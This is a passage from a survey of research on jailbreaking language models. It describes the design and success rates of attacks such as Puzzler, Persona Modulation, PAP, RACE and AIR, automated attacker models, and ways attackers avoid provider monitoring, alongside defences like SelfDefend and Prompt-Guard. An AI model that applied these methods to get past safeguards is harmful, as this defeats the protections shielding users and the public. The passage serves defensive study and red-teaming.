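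For a given target, success depended on the difference between the two scores. They define this capability gap as

gap = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(t / (1 − t))

where a is the attacker's score and t the target's, each between 0 and 1. The success rate S, for the best of the four methods with up to 25 attempts, then follows a curve. For the typical target,

ln(S / (1 − S)) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

Panfilov and colleagues use the curve to forecast how well human red teamers will do, assuming that a human scores 0.898. The formula gives a success rate of 49% against a target that scores 0.85, 31% against an equally capable target, and 11% against one that scores 0.95. If the curve holds, new models will become steadily harder for people to jailbreak, while each stronger open model will put the models already in use at greater risk.

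Hagendorff and colleagues similarly warn of "alignment regression", in which each generation of reasoning models could undermine the safeguards of earlier ones. Individual models can still depart far from the general trend. In their results, Qwen3 235B was capable but a poor attacker, partly because it still had its safety training, and Llama 3.1 70B resisted attacks better than the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. In Panfilov and colleagues' data, four early Llama models were much more robust than their scores predicted, probably because of heavier safety training.

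The curve may also fail for self-learning attackers. None of the four methods behind it carries lessons from one request to the next or updates the attacker's weights, and Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that a weak model trained to attack could do much better than its test score suggests. At the time, they thought this problem was limited because trained attackers often transferred poorly to newer targets. Later results from Hu and colleagues weaken that argument. Jailbreak-R1, a seven-billion-parameter attacker trained in 2025, succeeded on 58.5% of requests against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a far more capable model from 2026, and on 76.5% with Red-TTT. Those runs allowed 120 prompts instead of 25, which explains part of the difference.

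Nobody measured human red teamers, which further weakens any forecast for them. A multiple-choice score is a poor guide to a person's skill at jailbreaking, and people can also use these attackers as tools.

### What the learning costs

Success rates at a fixed query budget don't count the work done before the first query. J2 needs an expert-written conversation and, for its best results, eight human strategies. RedDarwin began with 47 published attacks. OpenAI used about as much computing power on GPT-Red as on the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model, which is more than most attackers have. Red-TTT needs less, but it requires an attacker model whose weights the user can change and hardware to update them.

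Building a library or training an attacker takes substantial resources up front, but later attacks need few. A developer who limits queries per customer would hinder J2 much more than an agent that starts with RedDarwin's finished programs, because J2 may need hundreds of messages.

### Refusing the attacker's role, and using it for repair

Developers could train models to refuse to act as attackers. Hagendorff and colleagues call for this, and J2 offers some evidence that it's possible. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept going back to refusing even after it had agreed to help, so Kritz and colleagues couldn't use it as an attacker. The refusal also has to come early. OpenAI's o3 often backed out too, but mostly after the target had replied, when the attack was already over.

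Such training would be of little use for open models, because an attacker could remove the refusals by fine-tuning, as Panfilov and colleagues did for all 22 of their attackers. They recommend instead that developers measure how well a model attacks other models before releasing it, and retest existing systems whenever a much stronger open model appears. Training closed models to refuse to act as attackers could also hinder legitimate red teamers, who need capable attackers to find faults first.

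The other response is to run these attackers against one's own models and train the models on the successful attacks. Wallace and colleagues found that targets became more robust when trained against an attacker that learned alongside them than when trained against a fixed one. OpenAI has used predecessors of GPT-Red in training since GPT-5.2 and used GPT-Red itself to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red's indirect prompt injections then succeeded against GPT-5.6 in fewer than 4% of attempts in scenarios not used in training. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a set written by people; one apparent success turned out to be a grading error.

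Those tests covered prompt injection, and the protection seems weaker against jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 Sol belongs to the model family that OpenAI hardened with GPT-Red, yet RedDarwin's agent jailbroke it on all 50 requests, using at most four queries for each.

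## Indirect attacks: requests whose intent is hidden

Refusal training and guard models both depend on recognising a harmful request. An indirect attack hides that request, so checking the prompt's wording reveals little. In the soup example, the target might answer several questions about a busy kitchen without the word "recipe" appearing in any of them. The attack works only if the target can infer what the attacker wants and its refusal training does not cause it to refuse.

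The five methods in Xu and Parhi's indirect class differ in how much of the request they hide. Puzzler omits the request entirely, while PAP usually still names the subject and adds a reason for asking about it.

### Puzzler: clues in place of the request

A model that refuses to help with something harmful will often explain how to prevent it. Chang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Play Guessing Game with LLM*, built Puzzler on that difference. It has three stages:

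1. A model lists ways to prevent what the request asks for. For the soup, these would be ways for the restaurant to keep its recipe secret.
2. A model drops the measures that are too general to point to the request, and describes a way around each of the others.
3. The target receives only these workarounds, set in a fictional scene. It has to infer their purpose and write out the whole plan.

(Xu and Parhi's summary reverses the filter in the second stage. Puzzler keeps the measures that relate directly to the request.)

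A person writes the instructions for each stage, and GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 then carry out all the stages. The target's replies do not affect the clues.

Three of the paper's authors judged the replies. They counted a jailbreak only when all three found something negative, immoral or illegal in the reply, which is a low bar for content. They also recorded how many of the jailbroken replies followed the original request. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all requests that got a harmful reply on the right subject. These are the results on 50 AdvBench requests:

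| Target | Jailbroken | Of those, followed the request | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 86.0% | 86% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 88.0% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98% | 87.8% | 86% |
| Gemini Pro | 92% | 89.1% | 82% |
| Llama 2-13B | 32% | 81.3% | 26% |
| Llama 2-7B | 4% | 100% | 4% |

Results on a second set of 100 requests were similar. TAP jailbroke GPT-4 on only 34% of the AdvBench requests in this test, although its designers had reported 90% on an AdvBench set of the same size. The two tests used different judges and settings, but TAP's low score here still makes Puzzler's lead hard to interpret.

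Llama 2-7B resisted Puzzler in a way that made it somewhat less useful. It answered only 20% of the first-stage questions, which merely ask how to prevent harm. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model reacts to sensitive words whatever the purpose of the question.

A different judge gave a very different result for the same model. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran Puzzler on Llama 2-7B with 100 JailbreakBench requests and recorded a success rate of 99% in *SELFDEFEND*. They counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The requests also differed, but that probably doesn't explain the 95-point gap.

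### Persona Modulation: a compliant character

In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) split the request between a character and a question. The attacker chooses a category of harm, a question that could serve it, a character who would answer in a harmful way, and a prompt that gets the target to play that character. In the soup example, the category could be kitchen secrets, the question could be "What is for lunch?", and the character could be a cook who can't keep secrets.

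A person chooses the category and writes one prompt that gets GPT-4 to assist. GPT-4 then writes the question, the characters and the prompts. It receives no feedback from the target, so it doesn't improve characters that fail.

The test covered 43 categories with one question each. For every question, GPT-4 generated five characters and three prompts for each character, and the target answered each prompt three times. This gave 45 replies per category and 1,935 per target. GPT-4 also judged the replies.

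| Target | Harmful replies, question alone | Harmful replies, with character |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 2 | 1.40% | 61.03% |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.23% | 35.92% |
| GPT-4 | 0.23% | 42.48% |

These figures are shares of replies, so repeated attempts don't raise them as they raise an attack success rate. In a sample of 300 replies that the researchers labelled by hand, 91% of those the judge flagged were harmful, but it found only about 65% of the harmful ones. If those error rates held for GPT-4's replies, the true share of harmful replies would be about 59% (42.48% × 0.91 / 0.65).

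The 185-fold rise in GPT-4's rate of harmful responses, which Shah and colleagues stress, is weak evidence about refusals. Their printed examples include general questions about current events and society, which a model can answer harmlessly without refusing. The baseline is therefore low partly because the question alone does not ask for anything harmful.

The attack succeeded most often in categories where the harm is a hostile opinion, with 96% for xenophobia, 83% for disinformation and 81% for sexism. A model needs little expertise to voice such an opinion in character. For practical instructions, Shah and colleagues relied more on a semi-automated version, in which a person corrects the characters and continues the conversation. They estimate that this takes 10 to 30 minutes, compared with one to four hours by hand. They give examples of the semi-automated version but no success rate.

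### PAP: a reason to comply

Persuasion attacks keep the request but change the argument for granting it. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected 40 persuasion techniques from psychology, sociology, marketing and other fields, ranging from logical appeals and endorsements by authorities to threats. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to rewrite any request using a given technique. They call the rewritten requests persuasive adversarial prompts (PAPs).

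The first version of this paraphraser learned from 120 rewrites of one request, three per technique, but could rewrite new requests too. The researchers used it to generate 33,600 prompts for GPT-3.5, covering 42 requests in 14 risk categories. A GPT-4 judge rated each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. GPT-3.5 blocked all the plain requests, but each category had some persuasive versions that succeeded.

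In a second study, Zeng and colleagues retrained the paraphraser on 230 successful prompts and tested it on 50 AdvBench requests. For each request, the attack now tried the techniques one by one, each in a new conversation, until the judge gave a score of 5. A full trial used all 40 techniques, and the longest runs allowed ten trials, or 400 prompts per request.

| Target | PAP, 3 trials | PAIR | GCG | PAP, 10 trials |
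| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2-7B | 68% | 30% | 16% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 42% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 54% | 0% | 92% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 4% | 0% | – |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 4% | 4% | – |

The large budget accounts for much of the 92% success rate. If attempts were independent, each prompt would need only a 0.63% chance of success to reach 92% over 400 prompts. The target's replies do not affect the next prompt, and the judge's verdict determines only whether the attack continues. Results were used to improve the method just once, between the two studies.

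Claude 2 resisted PAP completely in three trials but had the highest rate of harmful replies under Persona Modulation. The judges measured different things, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Still, a developer could not have predicted either result from the other.

### RACE and AIR: the request spread over a conversation

The three methods above send the target one disguised prompt at a time. Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Augmented Conversation for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models*, recast the request as a reasoning problem that the target solves over up to three turns. No single turn states the harmful goal, but the solution contains it. Their method, RACE, uses a second copy of the target as the attacker model, and three modules choose what it sends:

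- **Gain-guided exploration** compares several candidate questions and keeps the one whose answer should reveal most about the original request.
- **Self-play** rehearses that question against another copy of the model and adjusts it to make a refusal less likely.
- **Rejection feedback** takes over if the real target refuses. The attacker model examines the refusal and recasts the question as a different problem.

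RACE therefore has a full refinement loop, and it needs no human help once someone has written its instructions. The first module uses an idea from information theory:

gain = H(answer | conversation so far) − H(answer | conversation so far and new question)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose the secret herb in the soup is equally likely to be any of four herbs, so the uncertainty is 2 bits. A question that rules out two herbs leaves 1 bit, so its gain is 1 bit. A question about the history of soup rules out none, so its gain is 0. Nobody can calculate these values for free text, so RACE has a language model estimate them.

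Ying and colleagues tested RACE on 50 AdvBench requests and 400 from HarmBench, with a language model as the judge:

| Target | AdvBench: TAP | AdvBench: RACE | HarmBench: TAP | HarmBench: RACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2-9B | 60.0% | 84.0% | 55.0% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2-7B | 66.0% | 96.0% | 55.8% | 56.3% |
| GLM-4-9B | 78.0% | 100% | 62.5% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.0% | 88.0% | 50.3% | 62.5% |
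| GPT-4 | 82.0% | 86.0% | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 94.0% | 59.5% | 82.8% |

On the larger and more varied test set, RACE barely outperforms TAP on two of the six targets. RACE also queries the model more than its three-turn limit suggests, because it sends candidate questions and rehearsals to other copies of the target. A company selling access to the target would receive those queries too, and Ying and colleagues list this overhead as a limitation.

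*You Know What I'm Saying* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2024) describes a method outside Xu and Parhi's list, Attack via Implicit Reference (AIR), which hides the request in the links between harmless parts. A model rewrites the request as a writing task with several sections. One section names the subject, and another covers the behaviour without naming the subject. A follow-up message then asks for more detail. Extra sections give the target model more harmless work, which makes its objectives compete.

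On 100 JailbreakBench requests, with up to 20 rewrites each, AIR succeeded on 95% against GPT-4o, 94% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 90% against Qwen2-72B and 88% against Llama 3-70B. First-attempt success rates ranged from 42% to 59%. When the same judge scored both attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, PAIR succeeded on only 2% of requests and AIR on 93%. A model can therefore be good at spotting rewritten requests and still miss a request that it has to piece together itself.

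Within the Llama 3 and Qwen2 families, larger models refused about as often as smaller ones but were more likely to give the harmful answer. Wu, Mei and colleagues attribute this to the larger models' better use of context. A small model may fail to connect the sections, just as it may fail to understand a request in Zulu.

### DIE and the vocabulary of psychology

Dual Intention Escape (DIE) is Xu and Parhi's only example of cognitive manipulation. It is based on anchoring, people's tendency to let the first information they receive influence their later judgements. The attack first sets an anchor by either splitting the request into harmless-looking pieces or pairing it with a harmless request. Further prompts then steer the target model back towards the original subject, partly by asking it to revise its own earlier reply, so the outcome depends on how the model responds along the way.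 Xu and Parhi report no target models, judge or success rate for DIE, so their account explains the attack's design but is not evidence that it works.

The psychological terms might explain why these attacks work, or they might only describe the kinds of text in the prompts. PAP offers the best evidence that the terms mark real differences between attacks. A check found that 92.9% of its prompts applied the intended technique. Success also varied by technique, with logical appeals and endorsements by authorities working more than 60% of the time in some categories and threats doing poorly.

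But each persuasion technique also changes the prompt's content. An appeal to authority, for example, adds a respectable purpose, and a model may refuse less often because the request now resembles legitimate ones in its training data. To separate this effect from that of persuasion, researchers would need a control that adds the same background without the persuasion. The broad comparison in Zeng and colleagues' first study was between persuasive prompts and plain requests.

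The other results don't favour a psychological explanation either:

- A technique's strength depends on the subject. Logical appeals worked well for unauthorised legal advice and poorly for political campaigning, while negative emotional appeals showed the opposite pattern.
- Authority was among the strongest techniques for PAP but generally the weakest of PAIR's three approaches.
- Zeng and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to persuade. After three trials, GPT-4 was ahead of GPT-3.5 by one request out of 50, and after ten trials it was behind by one.
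- The Claude models could presumably follow an argument as well as GPT-3.5 could, yet PAP failed on them. Zeng and colleagues point to Claude's training with feedback from AI models, which is a difference in safety training.

They also report that defences designed against persuasion worked against other kinds of attack, and take this as a sign that persuasion and other jailbreaks are linked. It could equally mean that the persuasive wording is incidental and all these prompts exploit the same gap in refusal training.

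Anchoring is even harder to test on a language model. Every word a model writes depends on the text before it, so an early passage will influence a later answer whether or not the model has anything like a human bias. A test would have to keep the content fixed and change only its order. For now, the psychological literature has been a useful source of varied prompts, but the evidence does not fully support claims about the model's susceptibility.

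It is also unclear how much RACE's success depends on its use of reasoning problems. On three open models, it succeeded 93.3% of the time with common-sense problems, 89.3% with mathematical ones, 86.0% with causal ones and 85.3% with symbolic ones. The kind of reasoning made little difference, so the benefit may come mostly from dividing the request.

### When the disguise changes the question

An indirect attack can avoid a refusal and still fail, because the target has to infer a request that the attacker never states. Hiding more of the request gives the target more ways to infer it wrongly. For example, a target given clues about a restaurant's soup might produce a plan for copying the menu.

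In Puzzler's results on GPT-4, drift from the original request affected 12% of the jailbroken AdvBench replies. The three judges knew the original request and decided what counted as following it. A judge that sees only the reply can't check for drift. Persona Modulation's judge read the reply and the name of the category, then checked whether the text contained harmful content of that kind. By that standard, a reply would count as a success even if it gave different harmful content from the same category than the attacker wanted.

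Wang and colleagues measured how closely attack prompts match the original request, using a similarity score derived from CLIP, a model that compares inputs by meaning. On Llama 2, GCG's prompts scored about 0.85 because they contain the request word for word, while Puzzler's scored about 0.67. The researchers then had a guard model state the intent behind each prompt. Its statements scored 0.91 for GCG and 0.79 for Puzzler, the lowest of the nine English-language attacks. Even when tasked with finding the hidden request, the guard model recovered it less exactly from Puzzler's prompts, and the target model presumably does too.

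Most designers include some way to correct drift from the goal. RACE favours questions that stay close to the goal, and removing the module that does this lowered its success rate by up to 14 points, the largest drop from removing any of its three modules. AIR's follow-up message removes unrelated material. DIE's later prompts repair replies that have drifted from the goal or even reversed it, such as a reply that explains how to guard a secret when the attacker wanted the secret itself. These corrections move the conversation back towards the request, which gives a guard model more to detect.

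### Screening for intent

Defences that alter characters have little effect here, since a few typos don't change what a set of clues means. SmoothLLM recognised only 4% of Puzzler's prompts as jailbreaks and lowered RACE's success rate by 5 to 13 points. Reminding the target to check its own output lowered RACE's success rate more, by 8 to 26 points. Having a model rephrase each prompt reduced PAP's success rate from 92% to 34% on Llama 2 and to 60% on GPT-4, but it also alters ordinary users' questions.

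SelfDefend, the method in Wang and colleagues' paper, has a second model read each prompt while the target model answers it. This guard model uses one of two instructions. With the direct version, the guard identifies any part of the prompt that breaks the safety rules. With the intent version, it summarises what the user really wants and then judges the summary. The system holds back the target's answer until the guard replies. If the guard finds no problem, it replies "No" and the user receives the answer. Otherwise the system sends a refusal that names the harmful part.

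As a guard, GPT-3.5 let through 98% of Puzzler's prompts with the direct instruction, but only 22% when asked to summarise the intent first. GPT-4 let through 27% with the direct instruction and 36% when asked to summarise the intent first, so a more capable model may infer the intent without being told to.

GPT-4 is expensive to run on every message, so Wang and colleagues used its verdicts on about 39,000 prompts to train small guards based on Llama 2-7B. The next table gives the share of prompts that each guard let through when the target was GPT-4. The last column covers 805 ordinary requests, and a higher figure is better there. DrAttack, another indirect attack, splits a request into fragments and replaces the harmful words.

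| Guard | PAIR | DrAttack | Puzzler | Ordinary requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard | 43% | 98% | 93% | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 35% | 91% | 64% | 99.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 33% | 59% | 42% | 98.6% |
| SelfDefend, direct | 17% | 71% | 12% | 96.9% |
| SelfDefend, intent | 19% | 18% | 19% | 99.5% |
| Both SelfDefend guards | 12% | 18% | 12% | 96.8% |

The intent guard let through nearly the same share of all three attacks, so hiding the request gave the attacker almost no advantage against it. The direct guard did well against Puzzler because the clues contain suspicious content, but it failed against DrAttack because the substitute words are harmless. These figures count prompts that passed the guard, so they don't depend on the unreliable refusal-phrase rule, but they include prompts that GPT-4 would have refused anyway.

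The extra delay for ordinary requests was at most about 0.01 seconds with the small guards, because "No" is a short answer. The intent guard blocked only 0.5% of ordinary requests, but its false alarms are harder to assess because few everyday questions resemble an indirect attack. A locksmith with a legitimate reason to ask how burglars get around a lock may use the same words as an attacker, and a guard that infers intent could easily block the request.

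Wang and colleagues report that the small guards also withstood attacks adapted to them. But their ten attacks did not include PAP or a conversation like RACE's, and the guards learned from single opening messages. To catch a request spread over three turns, a guard would have to read the whole conversation and infer where it was heading.

A developer can also screen the reply, because that is where a successful attack's harmful content appears. The judge in Persona Modulation gives a rough idea of how well this might work. Without access to the character or the prompt, it flagged about two-thirds of the harmful replies, with few false alarms. Developers can screen replies in conversations too, but they may miss harm spread over several harmless-looking answers.

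### Tests on newer models

The newest models these methods were tested on are reasoning models from around the start of 2025. RACE succeeded on 82% of AdvBench requests against OpenAI's o1 and 92% against DeepSeek-R1. Without any attack, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking gave harmful answers to 20% of the requests, compared with 2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which suggests to Ying and colleagues that reasoning ability can add risk. But o1 resisted the older attacks better than GPT-4 and GPT-4o did. Ying and colleagues credit this to its training to reason about safety policies, so what a model learns to reason about seems to affect safety more than whether it reasons.

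Multi-turn attacks on later models have had mixed results, and conversation alone does not guarantee success against a well-trained model. The English conversations that Marx and Dunaiski replayed usually succeeded, but Hagendorff and colleagues' attackers rarely got a top-scoring answer from Claude 4 Sonnet.

Nguyen and colleagues' 2026 comparison tested PAP only against small open models, and the judges disagreed widely about its success. The closest evidence for models released in 2026 comes from RedDarwin, whose coding agent revised published attacks and more than doubled their average success rate. An indirect attack that fails on a current model as published may likewise succeed after revision, so a developer who tests only the original prompts could overestimate how well the model detects hidden intent.

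## What access and resources each category needs, and how the categories compare in tests

A developer deciding which attacks to prepare for needs to know who could carry them out as well as how often they succeed. More people could carry out an attack that needs only a translation website than one that needs an expert and hundreds of messages. The table lists what Xu and Parhi's five categories require, based on the main tests of the methods they list. "Single" means that each prompt starts a new conversation.

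| Category | Access to target | Turns | Feedback needed | Helper models | Human input | Typical query budget per request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based | Black-box | Single | Replies or their scores | One to write prompts, one to judge replies | Instructions for the attacker model; 77 templates for GPTFuzzer | 90 (PAIR), 400 (TAP), 500 (GPTFuzzer) |
| Translation-based | Black-box | Single | None | A translation service | Choice of languages | 1 per language |
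| Self-learning (J2) | Black-box | Up to 6 | Replies, verdicts with reasons, record of failures | A refusal-trained attacker model and a judge | One expert conversation with the attacker model; eight written strategies | Up to 540 messages |
| Implicit | Black-box | Single; up to 3 for RACE | None for Puzzler and Persona Modulation; a verdict for PAP; replies for RACE | One to write clues or characters; a fine-tuned paraphraser for PAP; a second copy of the target for RACE | Instructions for each stage; 40 persuasion techniques for PAP | From 1 final prompt (Puzzler) to 400 (PAP) |
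| Cognitive manipulation (DIE) | Black-box | Several | Earlier replies | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The row for DIE is the least certain, because Xu and Parhi explain its design without giving test results.

All these methods work with black-box access to the target, so anyone with an ordinary account could try them, and access does not distinguish direct attacks from indirect ones. The methods differ in the resources and skill they require and in their use of feedback, but these differences only partly match the division between direct and indirect attacks. Translation is a direct attack that uses no feedback, while RACE is an indirect attack with a full refinement loop.

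### Helpers and human work

GPTFuzzer starts from templates that people wrote, whereas PAIR and TAP start from instructions. Templates are easy to find online, but prompts derived from them resemble one another, which makes them easier to detect. In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that a small guard model called Prompt-Guard cut GPTFuzzer's average success rate from 58% to 1%. Prompt-Guard lowered the rates for PAIR and TAP by only 8 and 6 percentage points.

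Translation-based attacks take the least skill. The attacker doesn't need an attacker model and can read the translated replies instead of using a judge. The translation service limits the attack because it determines which languages are available and how many translation errors reach the target.

J2 requires most of its human work only once, because others can reuse the expert's conversation for new requests and on most other models. If developers train their models to refuse that conversation, someone has to find a new one.

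PAP's fine-tuned paraphraser may not be essential. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) had Llama 3 70B write the prompts instead, using the same 40 techniques. Hong and colleagues excluded attacks that depend on a fine-tuned local helper because the results would be hard to reproduce, but they still included a persuasion attack. Neither test compares prompts from a fine-tuned paraphraser with prompts from an ordinary model.

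RACE uses a second copy of the target model, which requires more computing power if the model is open or more queries bought from its provider if it is closed.

The choice of helper can matter a great deal, and in one test of ABJAttack a cooperative helper was more useful than a capable one. ABJAttack turns a request into material for the target to analyse. Hong and colleagues used it to attack Qwen3-8B with different helpers. With Vicuna-13B, an old model with weak safeguards, the attack succeeded on 61% of 100 requests. The success rate was 44% with GPT-4o mini, 42% with the much newer GPT-5.2, and 27% with Qwen3-8B itself as the helper. The two OpenAI models refused to help with 12% and 14% of the requests, but even on the rest the attack succeeded only about half the time.

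The helpers also succeeded on different requests. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 had only 18 successes in common, and at least one of the four helpers succeeded on 88% of the requests. An attacker with several cheap helpers may therefore do better than one with a single good helper, although the 88% figure is based on four attempts per request.

### Gray-box and white-box attacks

None of Xu and Parhi's examples needs more than black-box access. Greater access gives the attacker more information from each failed attempt. Suppose a target refuses two versions of the soup request in identical words. With black-box access, the attacker can't tell which version came closer to working. With gray-box access, the attacker might see that the chance of the reply opening with a list of ingredients was 0.1% for the first version and 2% for the second, and continue from the second. With white-box access, an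 attack such as GCG can also compute gradients, which estimate how each possible change to the prompt would affect that chance.

An attack's access level can depend on whether one counts the access needed to search for the prompt or only the access needed to send the finished prompt. LAA adds a string of characters to a ready-made template and changes the string at random, keeping the changes that help. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) class LAA as gray-box because its search uses log probabilities, while Chu and colleagues class it as black-box. Luo and Han took a finished template and string from LAA's published code and sent them to target models using black-box access. They listed this attack among those that transfer from white-box searches.

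Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* that gray-box attacks may lose strength when a company's interface returns only text, without probabilities. An attacker can still find a prompt on an open model and send it to the closed one. But in Luo and Han's test, transferred GCG strings did little against newer closed models. With 15 attempts per request, they succeeded on 15% of requests against GPT-4o and 2% against Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 7% and 5% for sending the plain request 15 times.

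White-box access did not give a clear advantage in direct tests either. On the five open models where Chu and colleagues ran GCG, it averaged 57%, the same as TAP. GCG had 500 optimisation steps per question, while TAP could make at most 50 changes to its prompts. Hong and colleagues found that their four white-box attacks turned a safe reply into a harmful one on 22.5% of all requests, compared with 21.0% for a group of black-box methods including PAIR, TAP and GPTFuzzer. The white-box attacks averaged 59 calls per request, and the black-box group averaged 2.4.

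An attacker who controls how a model generates text can jailbreak it without a special prompt. Generation Exploitation sends the unaltered question and varies the settings that control randomness. On the same five open models, Chu and colleagues tried 50 settings per question and recorded a 68% success rate, while PAIR averaged 53%. Some of this success comes from having 50 chances, since the unaltered question with a single reply had a 40% success rate.

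Someone with the weights can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, as Panfilov and colleagues did. Wu and colleagues describe this as the most invasive kind of white-box attack, and the damage lasts because retraining changes the model itself. The black-box attacks in Xu and Parhi's scheme are therefore most relevant to models that a company runs on its own servers, where it can also monitor incoming prompts.

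### What the provider can see

The company running the target sees very different traffic from each category.

| Category | What arrives | Rate limits and account monitoring | Screening of prompts and replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based | Dozens or hundreds of prompts on one subject, many of them refused | Can stop a search before it succeeds | Catches GPTFuzzer's templates more easily than PAIR's or TAP's prose |
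| Translation-based | One prompt per language | Little to count | Needs a guard that can read the language |
| Self-learning | Hundreds of messages from J2; few from an attacker that trained elsewhere | Hinders J2 most | Has to follow a conversation |
| Implicit | One disguised prompt from Puzzler; up to 400 from PAP | Depends on the method | Has to infer the intent or check the reply |
| Cognitive manipulation | A conversation that keeps returning to one subject | Probably little to count | Has to follow a conversation |

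Failed queries matter because a company can suspend an account after repeated refusals. Suppose each prompt in a search has an independent 2% chance of success. With 80 prompts per request, the attack succeeds on about 80% of requests. If the company suspends the account after ten refusals, the success rate falls to about 18%. By contrast, AIR, which hides a request in a writing task, worked on the first attempt about half the time, so it would often succeed before triggering a suspension.

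GPTFuzzer's prompts should be the easiest to link, because each one contains the question word for word. PAIR and TAP reword the request, so the company would have to group prompts by meaning. It would have to translate incoming prompts to link the same question asked in nine languages.

Some companies already monitor accounts. Luo and Han cite Anthropic's policy of applying stricter filters to accounts that it has flagged for repeated violations. This was one of their reasons for testing mostly models below the frontier, since a filter that changed during the experiment would have made runs inconsistent. They also set query budgets partly to reflect the risk that repeated suspicious prompts lead to detection. But they didn't measure how much monitoring lowers an attack's success rate, and neither did Chu and colleagues or Hong and colleagues. The main argument for monitoring is the number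 of failed queries that the loops produce.

Attackers can avoid this monitoring by spreading a search over several accounts, or by running it on an open model and sending only the best prompts to the closed one, as GPTFuzzer did. Prompts to a helper model may also reveal the attack. Persona Modulation asks GPT-4 to write its characters, so OpenAI could notice those requests even when the target belongs to another company. Attackers can avoid this by running an open helper model themselves.

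### Which categories the common tests cover

Three large studies have run many attacks under shared conditions. None of them covers all five categories.

| | Chu and colleagues | Hong and colleagues | Luo and Han |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks | 17 | 20 | 19 |
| Models in the main attack test | 9 | 11 | 6 |
| Rule-based | GPTFuzzer, PAIR, TAP | GPTFuzzer, PAIR, TAP | GPTFuzzer, TAP |
| Translation-based | Zulu | A multilingual attack | MultiJail |
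| Self-learning | None | None | None |
| Implicit | None of Xu and Parhi's four | A persuasion attack | PAP |
| Cognitive manipulation | None | None | None |

None of the three studies includes J2, Puzzler, Persona Modulation, RACE or DIE. The studies by Hong and colleagues and by Luo and Han also exclude attacks that take place over several turns of conversation, so they could not have tested J2 or RACE as designed. This evidence is not enough to rank the five categories.

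JailbreakRadar includes two attacks that fine-tune a helper model, the closest it comes to self-learning. One, AdvPrompter, averaged 34% on the five open models. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that AdvPrompter is trained before the attack and needs gray-box access. The code for the other, MasterKey, was unavailable, so the researchers applied a template from its paper to an existing jailbreak prompt. That result therefore shows little about what a trained attacker can do.

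### JailbreakRadar: 17 attacks and eight defences

Chu and colleagues combined the usage policies of five companies into 16 violation categories and wrote or collected ten questions for each. They attacked five small open models, as well as GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4 Turbo judged whether a reply gave the requested content. In the earlier version of the study, the judge also had to reject replies that merely translated or reworded the question, a common failure of translation attacks.

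The next table gives average success rates with no defence, with each of three defences alone, and with all eight defences together. It includes DrAttack, which splits up and rewords the request, because that attack is the closest to Xu and Parhi's implicit category.

| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | Prompt-Guard | Llama Guard 3 | All eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPTFuzzer | 58% | 58% | 1% | 18% | 0% |
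| PAIR | 64% | 64% | 56% | 33% | 16% |
| TAP | 65% | 65% | 59% | 38% | 19% |
| Zulu | 30% | 4% | 29% | 24% | 4% |
| DrAttack | 63% | 63% | 57% | 41% | 36% |
| LAA | 87% | 87% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| GCG (open models only) | 57% | 9% | 12% | 17% | 2% |

LAA was the strongest attack when no defence was in place, but Prompt-Guard stopped it completely. Chu and colleagues found the same pattern in almost all the attacks that start from known templates, and concluded that researchers should give more attention to attacks that don't need templates. GPTFuzzer, PAIR and TAP belong to one category in Xu and Parhi's scheme, but a developer who tested only GPTFuzzer would greatly overestimate how well these defences work against PAIR and TAP.

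The perplexity filter accounts for the whole reduction in attack success in Zulu. A model with little training in Zulu assigns low probability to any Zulu sentence, so the filter would presumably block harmless questions too, making it impractical for a company with Zulu-speaking customers.

The plain question succeeded 42% of the time, so on average translation into Zulu made the models less likely to give a harmful answer. Translation raised the success rate only on GPT-3.5 (from 44% to 79%) and GPT-4 (from 38% to 76%). The rate stayed at 49% on DeepSeek-V3 and fell on the other six models, which fits the earlier evidence that the attack needs a model that knows the language well. GPTFuzzer also succeeded less often than the plain question on Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Chu and colleagues suggest that such models have learned to reject the jailbreak wording itself.

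The high rate for plain questions comes mostly from six categories, including political activities, impersonation and adult content, where models answered between 78% and 94% of the plain questions. The 17 attacks lowered the average rate in these categories from about 85% to 67%. In the other ten categories, which include terrorism and malicious software, they raised it from about 15% to 46%. A single average over all 16 categories therefore understates how much the attacks raised the rate for questions that models usually refuse.

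It also makes the 16% for PAIR and 19% for TAP under all eight defences hard to interpret. Some of the successes that remain may be answers to mild questions that neither the target nor the guards treat as harmful. The table of defended success rates has no row for the plain question, which would have shown whether this happened.

### Hong and colleagues: gains and losses on newer models

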